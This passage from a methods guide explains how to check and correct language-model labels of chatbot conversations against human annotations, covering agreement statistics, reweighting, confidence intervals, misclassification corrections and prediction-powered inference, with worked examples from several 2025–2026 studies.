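The model matched the gold labels about 76% of the time (first row of the table), roughly as often as the two annotators matched each other. If the gold label for each disputed prompt was one of the two original labels, the annotators matched the gold labels on about 88% of the 90 prompts on average, well above the model. The 88% is inflated because the annotators decided the gold labels themselves, so it would be fairer to compare the model with a third person who took no part in the discussion.

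Comparing the model's labels with each person's, as well as with the agreed label, shows where the errors are. On Baek and colleagues' seven broad topics, the two people and the model all gave the same label to 57 of 100 prompts. The model matched only one of the two people on 20 prompts, ten for each person, and all three labels differed on four. The remaining 19 are the most likely to be plain errors, because the two people agreed with each other and the model gave a different label.

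A study's conclusions can also depend on whose labels it uses. Baek and colleagues report that chatbots give direct answers less often when requests are long but contain little information. Only one of their two annotators' labels show this drop, although they report that both do. In that annotator's labels, the share of direct answers fell from 100% for a baseline group of requests to 43% for the long, vague ones. In the other annotator's labels, it was 92% for the baseline group and 93% for the long, vague requests. The second annotator had read the definition of a direct answer loosely and agreed better with the model after recoding under a stricter rule, so the problem was probably the codebook.

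The next step is to calculate agreement for each category. Precision is the share of the model's uses of a label that people confirm, and recall is the share of people's uses of that label that the model also finds. F1 combines the two. In the advice study, F1 measured against each of two people's labels was 0.96 and 1.00 for the topic of relationships and emotions, but only 0.64 and 0.51 for personal decisions, which make up 53% of the full dataset.

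### Reweighting a stratified sample

In a stratified sample, rare labels appear far more often than in the full data. To estimate agreement for all conversations, a researcher has to weight each group by its real size:

$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the agreement among sampled conversations with model label $k$, and $w_k$ is the share of all conversations with that label. Hicke and Tomlinson sampled 100 conversations for each of the three completion labels, and their annotators could skip any that were not in English. The table gives the annotators' agreement with the model. The shares in the second column are approximations that reproduce the published totals.

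| Model's label | Share of all conversations | First annotator agrees | Second annotator agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 83% | 60 of 78 (77%) | 79 of 83 (95%) |
| Partially completed | 5% | 20 of 87 (23%) | 15 of 92 (16%) |
| Not completed | 12% | 55 of 93 (59%) | 13 of 98 (13%) |
| Total, unweighted | | 52% | 39% |
| Total, reweighted | | 72% | 81% |

Reweighting roughly doubles the second annotator's agreement with the model, because most conversations have the label that this annotator nearly always accepted. The reweighted figure is a better estimate of agreement across the whole dataset, but it would mislead a company that wanted to know how often its chatbot fails, because the second annotator confirmed only 13% of the "not completed" labels.

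Recall needs reweighting too. The second annotator labelled 17 sampled conversations "not completed", and the model had given 13 of them the same label, for an apparent recall of 76%. Reweighting lowers this to about 58%. Most of the drop comes from one conversation that the model had labelled "completed", because each sampled conversation with that label represents many others. The 58% estimate is therefore very uncertain.

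Baek and colleagues' sample was also nearly balanced by topic, with 16 prompts that the model had labelled as personal decisions and 14 for each of the other six topics. They report unweighted agreement, which was 67% between the model and the first annotator. Weighting each topic by its share of the full dataset lowers this to about 62%. It also increases the margin of error to about 13 percentage points either way, because the 16 personal-decision prompts then represent more than half of the data.

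Kappa also depends on the mix of items. For each code, Moore and colleagues drew ten messages the model had flagged and ten at random. Kappa between the model and the human majority was 0.26 on the flagged half, 0.45 on the random half and 0.57 on both together. The combined figure is higher than either half's because the flagged half contains many more real cases, and the two halves are fairly easy to tell apart. On the random half, which is closer to ordinary messages, the model flagged 49 messages and people confirmed only 19 of them.

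### The margin of error on 100 items

Many checks use about 100 items, which leaves a wide margin of error. For an agreement rate $p$ on $n$ randomly chosen items, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 76% agreement on 100 items, the standard error is about 0.043 and the margin is 8.4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 84%. Halving the margin takes 400 items. A rough margin for kappa is the margin for percentage agreement divided by $1 - p_e$. The annotators' kappa of 0.71 on 90 developer prompts therefore has an interval from about 0.60 to 0.81, which spans three of Landis and Koch's categories.

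When several models are tested and the best is chosen, its score exaggerates its accuracy. Baumann and colleagues tried 11 models on the 100 gold labels, with two to four versions of the prompt, and picked the model with the highest score. Ten of the 11 scored between 66% and 76%. If ten labellers were each right 70% of the time and made independent errors, the best of them would score about 77% on average on 100 items. Real models tend to fail on the same items, so the exaggeration is probably smaller, but the chosen model's accuracy on new prompts is likely to be below 76%. Using one set of items to choose the model and another to measure its accuracy avoids the exaggeration.

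The gap between a model and the human ceiling has its own margin of error. On the broad advice topics, the model matched the first annotator on 67 prompts and the second annotator did so on 76, a gap of nine points. Because both comparisons use the same prompts, the margin depends only on the 29 prompts where just one of the two matched the first annotator. The margin is about ten points, so the model could match the first annotator as often as a second person does, or nearly 20 points less often.

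### When people disagree with each other

Low agreement between annotators can result from faulty categories as well as from carelessness. Hicke and Tomlinson's two annotators disagreed on whether the task was completed in 97 conversations. In 51 of these, the first chose "not completed" and the second chose "completed". Most of them had no concrete task, such as a conversation in which the user only wrote "Hi". Neither label fits such conversations, and a "no task" category would probably have prevented many of the disagreements.

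The same problem affected the model, which often labelled these conversations "not completed". Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat completion as a rough measure of how concrete the user's task was. That reading is sensible, but it means a rising completion rate could come from users making clearer requests, without the chatbot getting any better at fulfilling them.

Annotators sometimes agree more on broad distinctions than on fine ones. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied chatbots' replies to users who had challenged an answer. Annotators labelled whether the chatbot maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its original claim, with a kappa of 0.54. Merging "maintained" with "modified" and "abandoned" with "replaced" raised kappa to 0.67. A researcher who found the same pattern in intent labels could publish only the merged categories.

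Asking annotators how confident they are can help locate the difficult items. In the advice study, the model matched the first annotator on 89% of prompts when that annotator was confident and 41% when they were not. If most disagreements are on low-confidence prompts, the conversations may contain too little information.

When people often disagree with each other, matching their rate of agreement is weak evidence that a model labels well, though it is commonly treated as good enough. Suppose two people choose between "fix code" and "write text", and each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree on 68% of conversations. A model that is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of theirs, agrees with each of them on 68% too, even though one in five of its labels is wrong. A model that is always right would agree with each of them on 80%, so the rate at which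 people agree with each other isn't an upper limit on how often a model can agree with them.

A model's agreement with a human annotator can be misleading even when it is close to the agreement between people. Checking the items on which people agree is a simple way to tell whether the task is hard or the model labels poorly. In Alnasser and colleagues' study, the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, had a kappa of 0.52 with a human annotator on the four labels for the chatbot's claim, close to the 0.54 between people. They suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the fine distinctions rather than in the judge. But on the items where both people agreed, which should be easier, the judge gave the same label only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% with the merged labels.

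### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two kappas doesn't settle how much worse than a person a model can be and still be worth using. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal rule in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. It needs at least three human annotators who have labelled the same items:

1. The researcher sets one annotator aside. For each item, the model and that annotator each get a score for how well their label matches those of the remaining annotators.
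2. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the model scores at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator scores at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. A statistical test checks whether the model's share is greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance, $\varepsilon$. The allowance reflects the time and money that the model saves. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are crowdworkers, whose labels cost less.
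4. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

In symbols, the condition for annotator $j$ is

$$\rho_j^{\text{model}} > \rho_j^{\text{human}} - \varepsilon$$

where $\rho$ stands for the two shares in step 2. Suppose that on 100 conversations the model does better than an annotator on 10, worse on 15, and equally well on 75. The model's share is 0.85 and the annotator's is 0.90. With an allowance of 0.2, the model has to beat 0.70, and it does so by three standard errors. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 0.80, and its lead of one standard error could easily be chance. The same labels pass for an expert and fail for a crowdworker.

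The test requires the researcher to state in advance how much quality they would trade for lower cost, which a comparison of kappas leaves vague. A model can pass even if it does worse than the annotator, as it did in this example. The result covers all items together, so a labeller could miss every case of a rare intent and still pass. And because the other annotators provide the reference, the test can't detect a mistake that they share with the model. Three of the four studies in the table of recent checks had only two annotators, too few to run the test.

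### Human labels as a standard

Human annotators also have to infer the user's goal from the conversation. The user knows whether they wanted a faster script or an excuse to give their manager, but an annotator sees the same text as the model. If two annotators and a model all choose "fix code", they may have made the same reasonable but wrong guess. Collecting a single label from each annotator also hides other labels they would have accepted, which is the argument for collecting response sets, where annotators select every label they consider acceptable.

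In the studies by Baumann, Moore, and Hicke and Tomlinson, everyone who annotated conversations was an author of the paper. In the advice study, one of the two annotators was. Authors know the codebook well, which reduces careless errors. But they have also discussed what the categories are meant to capture, so they probably agree with each other more than two outsiders would. An outsider with only the written codebook is in a position closer to the model's.

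Gold labels can be wrong, so an item is worth rereading when the model's label differs from the gold label. But correcting only those items would favour the model, because any mistakes it shares with the gold labels would remain. The researcher should also reread a random sample of the items where the two labels match, preferably without knowing which items matched and which differed.

These objections limit what a human check can prove, but rerunning the model can't replace one. People can notice that the label "not completed" includes conversations with no task, which repeated runs would not reveal.

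### Combining the two kinds of test

Stability tests are best done first, because they are cheap and can expose a bad prompt before anyone spends hours labelling. The researcher can rerun the prompt, reword it and shuffle the options on a few hundred unlabelled conversations, then settle on a model and a prompt. People then label a new sample, and the model labels it several times under the same kinds of change. Having both results for each conversation helps to identify the cause of a problem:

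| | People agree | People disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's label is stable** | If it differs from people's label, the definition or the model is probably at fault, and voting won't help | The model may be breaking ties in a fixed way, so a steady published share could reflect its habit |
| **Model's label changes** | The text is clear enough for people, so a better prompt, another model or voting may help | The categories may overlap, so merging them or allowing several labels may help |

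Conversations with unstable labels deserve extra human attention, so a researcher can include more of them in the sample and reweight the results to account for this. But the sample also needs conversations with stable labels, because checking only the unstable ones would miss errors that the model repeats on every run, such as those in Gupta and colleagues' tests on software reports.

Researchers can reuse the human-labelled sample when the provider replaces the model or they edit the prompt. They can run the new version on the same conversations and compare its errors with the old version's. If they keep using the sample to adjust the prompt, it stops being a fair test, and people need to label some new conversations.

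## What label errors do to reported shares and effects

Human checks measure errors in the labels of individual conversations, but companies publish shares of all conversations, and researchers publish differences between groups of users. Missed cases and false alarms partly cancel when the labels are added up, but the remaining error can still be large compared with the published figure.

### From single errors to a share

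A labeller's sensitivity is the proportion of the conversations in a category that it puts there (another name for recall). Its specificity is the proportion of all other conversations that it keeps out. If $\theta$ is the true share of a category, $S_e$ the sensitivity and $S_p$ the specificity, the labeller reports a share of

$$p = S_e\,\theta + (1 - S_p)(1 - \theta)$$

The part before the plus sign covers the real cases that the labeller finds, and the rest covers false alarms.

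Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are about learning a concept, and the labeller has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. It correctly labels 85 of the 100 and wrongly adds 45 of the other 900. The reported share is then 13% instead of 10%, a relative error of 30%, even though the labeller classified 94% of the conversations correctly.

The same labeller would understate a common category. With these error rates, missed cases and false alarms cancel out when the true share is 25%, and a true share of 50% comes out as 45%. Rare categories are distorted most, relative to their true share, because nearly every conversation is a chance for a false alarm. If 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning, as OpenAI estimates, the reported share would be 5.1%. Even with a specificity of 99.9%, it would be 0.23%, about one and a half times the true share.

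### Recovering the true share

A researcher who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true share:

$$\theta = \frac{p + S_p - 1}{S_e + S_p - 1}$$

In the example, the corrected share is (0.13 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.80, or 10%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models and adds a confidence interval.

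In practice, researchers have to estimate the error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates sensitivity from the items that people put in the category and specificity from the items they left out. If people check 300 random conversations and 30 belong to the category, the specificity of 0.95 is estimated from the other 270 and has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. With that uncertainty alone, the corrected share could be anywhere from 7% to 13%.

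The correction's denominator is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that guesses. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when this number is small. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a judge checked the work of AI agents handling customer transactions and found only about a fifth of the known fault patterns. At that sensitivity, a reported fault rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. The paper treats this range as a rough illustration, because it measured sensitivity for patterns of fault instead of single turns. The formula also can't give an estimate for one batch in which the judge reported no faults.

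The formula also assumes that the error rates are the same in the human-labelled sample and in the full data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 pairs of items from peer reviews, applied them to 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges this assumption. For user intents, the assumption is often doubtful, because error rates, like overall accuracy, depend on the mix of requests. A labeller that often mistakes "fix code" for "learn a concept" will have lower specificity for "learn a concept" in a month with many coding conversations.

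### Equal and unequal errors between groups

When a labeller has the same error rates in two groups, the reported difference is

$$p_1 - p_2 = (S_e + S_p - 1)(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$$

With the error rates above, true shares of 10% and 20% are reported as 13% and 21%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, and a doubling looks like an increase of about 60%. Apart from chance, error rates that are the same in both groups can't create a gap when the true shares are equal, and they can't reverse a real gap unless the labeller is worse than guessing.

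When error rates differ between groups, they can create a false difference or hide a real one. Suppose the true share is 10% and the sensitivity is 0.85 in both groups, but the specificity is 0.95 in the first and 0.90 in the second. The reported shares would be 13.0% and 17.5%. With the same error rates, true shares of 16% and 10% would be reported as 17.8% and 17.5%.

Matching accuracy in the two groups doesn't rule this out, because the errors may run in opposite directions. In this invented example, the labeller is wrong equally often in both groups:

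| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 400 | 400 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 60 |
| False alarms | 60 | 100 |
| Wrong labels | 16% | 16% |
| Reported share | 36% | 44% |

### The AI persona experiment

*AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (September 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 9,586 new users of the chatbot Agnes AI to a warm, "relational" persona or a concise, neutral one. Over 18 days, the warm persona increased the number of chat rounds by 24.2%. Label errors can't affect that figure because it comes from the chatbot's logs.

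Other results do depend on labels. The researchers sorted users by the intent of their opening message (Task Execution, Socialization or Knowledge Exploration). They also gave each user an entropy score, which is 0 if all the user's messages have the same intent and 1 if they are spread evenly over the three.

To check the software's labels, two assistants classified 1,600 first sessions without knowing which persona each user had or which label the software had chosen. The sample had 200 sessions for each combination of persona and label, including a label for messages without substance. The software matched the final human label in 83.9% of sessions, with error rates of 16.3% for the warm persona and 16.0% for the neutral one. The researchers conclude that labeling errors are unlikely to systematically bias the effects they report for users with different intents.

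That conclusion is reasonable for the opening messages, and the design of the experiment supports it better than the matching error rates do. Users were randomly assigned a persona and wrote these messages before it replied, so label errors should be similar in both groups. The errors can still make the effects for different intents look more alike than they are. People confirmed between 72.3% and 90.5% of the labels, depending on the intent. Suppose 80% of the users labelled Socialization really came to socialise, and the persona increased their chat rounds by 20% but had no effect on the rest. If both kinds of user normally have the same number of chat rounds, the measured effect for the whole group would be 16%.

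The entropy results are less reliable. The warm persona raised entropy by 5.8% overall and by 9.2% in the first session of users who opened by socialising, but these scores also include messages users wrote after the persona replied. Someone talking to a warm persona may add small talk to a factual question, which could make the software more likely to label it Socialization. The human check covered only opening messages, so it can't rule this out.

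Even equal error rates could create a difference in entropy. A user who sends ten messages with the same intent has an entropy of 0, and a single wrong label raises it to about 0.30, which is above the study's average of 0.27. The warm persona led people to send more messages, which made at least one such error more likely. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because first-session chat rounds rose by about 16% for both Socialization and Knowledge Exploration users, while entropy rose significantly only for Socialization users.

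Testing the researchers' argument properly would require measuring sensitivity and specificity for each intent, separately for each persona, on messages sent after the first reply. With 200 true examples of an intent for each persona and a sensitivity of about 84%, the margin of error on the difference in sensitivity between two personas is about seven points. Narrowing it to three points would require about 1,150 true examples for each persona.

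### The Alibaba experiment

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested their labels more thoroughly in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*. In their experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, some customer service workers supervised an AI agent and took over chats when it had difficulty. Chats that the AI could handle became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. These results come from logs and customer ratings. To help explain them, the researchers had a Qwen3.5 model rate how much effort workers made after taking over.

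Ten runs of the labeller on 500 chats for each use agreed with a kappa above 0.90, and a different model agreed with the labeller at a kappa above 0.80. Two assistants then labelled 500 chats for each measure without knowing the labeller's labels or which workers had the AI agent. The labels they settled on matched the labeller's in 87% to 100% of chats, with kappas from 0.82 to 1.00.

Wang and colleagues argue that the remaining errors are more likely to be noise than systematic bias. Whether they are right depends on whether the errors are similar across the kinds of takeover they compare. The model labeled workers proactive in 44% of the takeovers that software triggered because a customer was frustrated, compared with 58% of those it triggered for a technical problem. But the researchers had told the model to give low scores when a chat contained little evidence, and workers wrote fewer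 messages to the frustrated customers (8.9 on average, against 10.0). The instruction may therefore have lowered scores more in the takeovers with frustrated customers.

Label errors could still explain the gap, even with 95% agreement on proactivity. If the 500 checked chats resembled the full data, about 64 of them were takeovers prompted by frustration. Eight or nine errors in the same direction among those 64 could produce the whole gap, and the model and the assistants disagreed on about 25 chats in total. It seems unlikely that so many errors would fall in that group and in the same direction, and the lower message counts, which don't depend on labels, also suggest that workers made less effort. Checking this directly would require sensitivity and specificity for each kind of takeover, but neither this study nor the persona study reports those measures by group.

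### How often conclusions change

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often label errors change a study's conclusion. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as finding the stance of a tweet. All the tasks already had reference labels, most of them from people. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

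The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses that a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with the reference labels and with every set of model labels and compared the conclusions at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Labels from | False effect | Missed effect | Reversed effect | Overall risk |
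|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random choice | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The false-effect rate is a percentage of the hypotheses for which the reference labels showed no significant difference, while the missed-effect and reversed-effect rates are percentages of those for which the labels showed one. The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates. It gives the two kinds of hypothesis equal weight, so it doesn't estimate how many published findings are wrong.

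Random labels (last row) hid nearly every real effect but rarely created a false one, as the formula for equal errors predicts. The models' labels created false effects about three times as often, which suggests that the models' error rates differed between the groups of texts.

High accuracy didn't guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 but led to the wrong conclusion half the time. The risk of a wrong conclusion wasn't related to how well human annotators agreed, and passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee reliable conclusions. When the reference labels gave a result just short of significance, the models' labels gave a significant one in close to 70% of cases.

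For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. This is less surprising given that there were at least 90 combinations to choose from, but the figure was still 69.7% with only the seven best models. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the most interesting result could easily publish a false effect without intending to. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them.

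All the models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer errors. Size alone brought diminishing returns, since moving from Llama 8B to 70B lowered the risk by only five points. The test was easier than real research in one respect, because it excluded texts on which annotators disagreed.

They tried 21 ways of using a small set of human labels to reduce the risk. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones left the rate of false effects at 30% to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no model labels lowered it to about 10%. Two statistical corrections, design-based supervised learning and confidence-driven inference, also greatly reduced false effects, and confidence-driven inference reached the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections missed real effects more often, by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest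 overall risk, about 20%.

A company with millions of conversations and a few hundred human labels has much more to gain from combining human and model labels than this result suggests. None of the datasets had more than 10,000 texts, and the human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset, which left little for the model to add.

### Correcting a share with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference combines them by using the human sample to measure how far the model's share is off. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this estimator for an average, which also works for a share:

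$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(f_j - y_j)$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the model puts a conversation in the category and 0 if it doesn't, and $y$ is the same for the human label. The estimator takes the share of all $N$ conversations that the model puts in the category and subtracts the amount by which the model overstates the share in the $n$ conversations people labelled.

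Suppose a model labels 100,000 conversations and puts 13% of them in one category. People then label a random 500 of those conversations and put 55 (11%) in the category, while the model put 70 of the same 500 (14%) there. The model overstates the share in the sample by three percentage points, so subtracting three points from 13% gives a corrected share of 10%.

The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{var}(f - y)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{var}(f)}{N}}$$

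If the model missed eight real cases in the sample and wrongly flagged 23 others, the margin of error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for the human labels alone. The margin is smaller because the model's errors vary less than the labels do.

With an inaccurate labeller, the correction can be less precise than the human labels alone. For a 10% category, this happens roughly when the model is wrong about more than 9% of conversations, and for a 1% category when it is wrong about more than 1%. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the model's labels a weight, $\lambda$:

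$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{all}} - p_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the human share in the sample, and the two $p$ terms are the model's shares in all the data and in the sample. A weight of 1 gives the original estimator, and a weight of 0 uses only the human labels. The method calculates the best weight from the data, and in the example this weight is about 0.65. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the model's labels are biased.

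| Method | Estimated share | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Model's labels alone | 13.0% | ±0.2 |
| 500 human labels alone | 11.0% | ±2.7 |
| Inverse of the error formula | 9.8% | ±2.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 10.0% | ±2.2 |
| The same with a weight of 0.65 | 10.4% | ±1.9 |

The tiny margin of error for the model's labels accounts only for sampling error, not for wrong labels. The weighted estimate is about as precise as one based on 1,050 human labels alone, so with the model's labels, people have to read about 550 fewer conversations.

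### Correcting a comparison between groups

Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions, which researchers use to compare groups or study trends. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) ran a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate and found that, without correction, a 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 40% of the time.

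The method replaces each label with a corrected value:

$$\tilde{y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{q_i}(y_i - g_i)$$

Here $g_i$ is a prediction of the human label, based on the model's label and any other useful information about the conversation. $R_i$ is 1 if people labelled the conversation and 0 if they didn't, and $q_i$ is the probability that the researcher selects it for human labelling.

Suppose people label one conversation in 100, and one of the labeled conversations has a prediction of 1 but a human label of 0. Its corrected value is 1 + 100 × (0 − 1), or −99. This is far outside the 0-to-1 range because the conversation represents 100 conversations, some of which probably have the same error. The researcher then runs the planned regression on the corrected values. If every conversation is equally likely to be selected for human labeling and the prediction is the model's label, the average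 corrected value is essentially the unweighted prediction-powered estimate.

In the persona experiment, people could label a random sample of later messages from both groups. The corrected values would then account for any difference in error rates between the personas, and the researchers wouldn't need to estimate sensitivity and specificity. They could also oversample rare or doubtful messages if they recorded each message's probability of being sampled.

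### What the corrections assume

Both methods work even if the labeller is inaccurate, provided the sample is properly drawn. In their standard form, the sample must come from the same data as the published figure, and every conversation must have a known, nonzero chance of selection. Having people read only the conversations that the model flagged breaks the second requirement, because the others can't be selected. For rare categories, the sample must also be large or stratified to contain enough real cases.

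The corrections treat the human labels as correct. If the codebook is faulty, or a forced choice makes annotators break ties in a particular way, the corrected share will be biased in the same way.

As with any human check, the researcher has to settle the model and prompt before using the sample. The correction also has to use the labels from the full run. If the model labelled the data in batches of 25 and the researcher then reruns it on the sample one conversation at a time, the correction will measure the errors of a different procedure.

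### When the categories themselves change

These methods all estimate the share of a predefined category. If open labelling produces a different list of categories each time the dataset is shuffled, the correction has no single true share to recover.

People could label a sample using each run's list of categories, and the correction would give accurate shares for each list. The company would then have two accurate reports that describe the same users differently. Neither report's margins of error would include that difference, and more human labels would narrow the margins without making the lists more similar. The researcher therefore has to settle on one list before drawing the sample for people to label. If a later run produces a new list, people have to label conversations again, because a conversation that belongs under "explanation" on the old list may or may not belong under "programming"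 on the new one.
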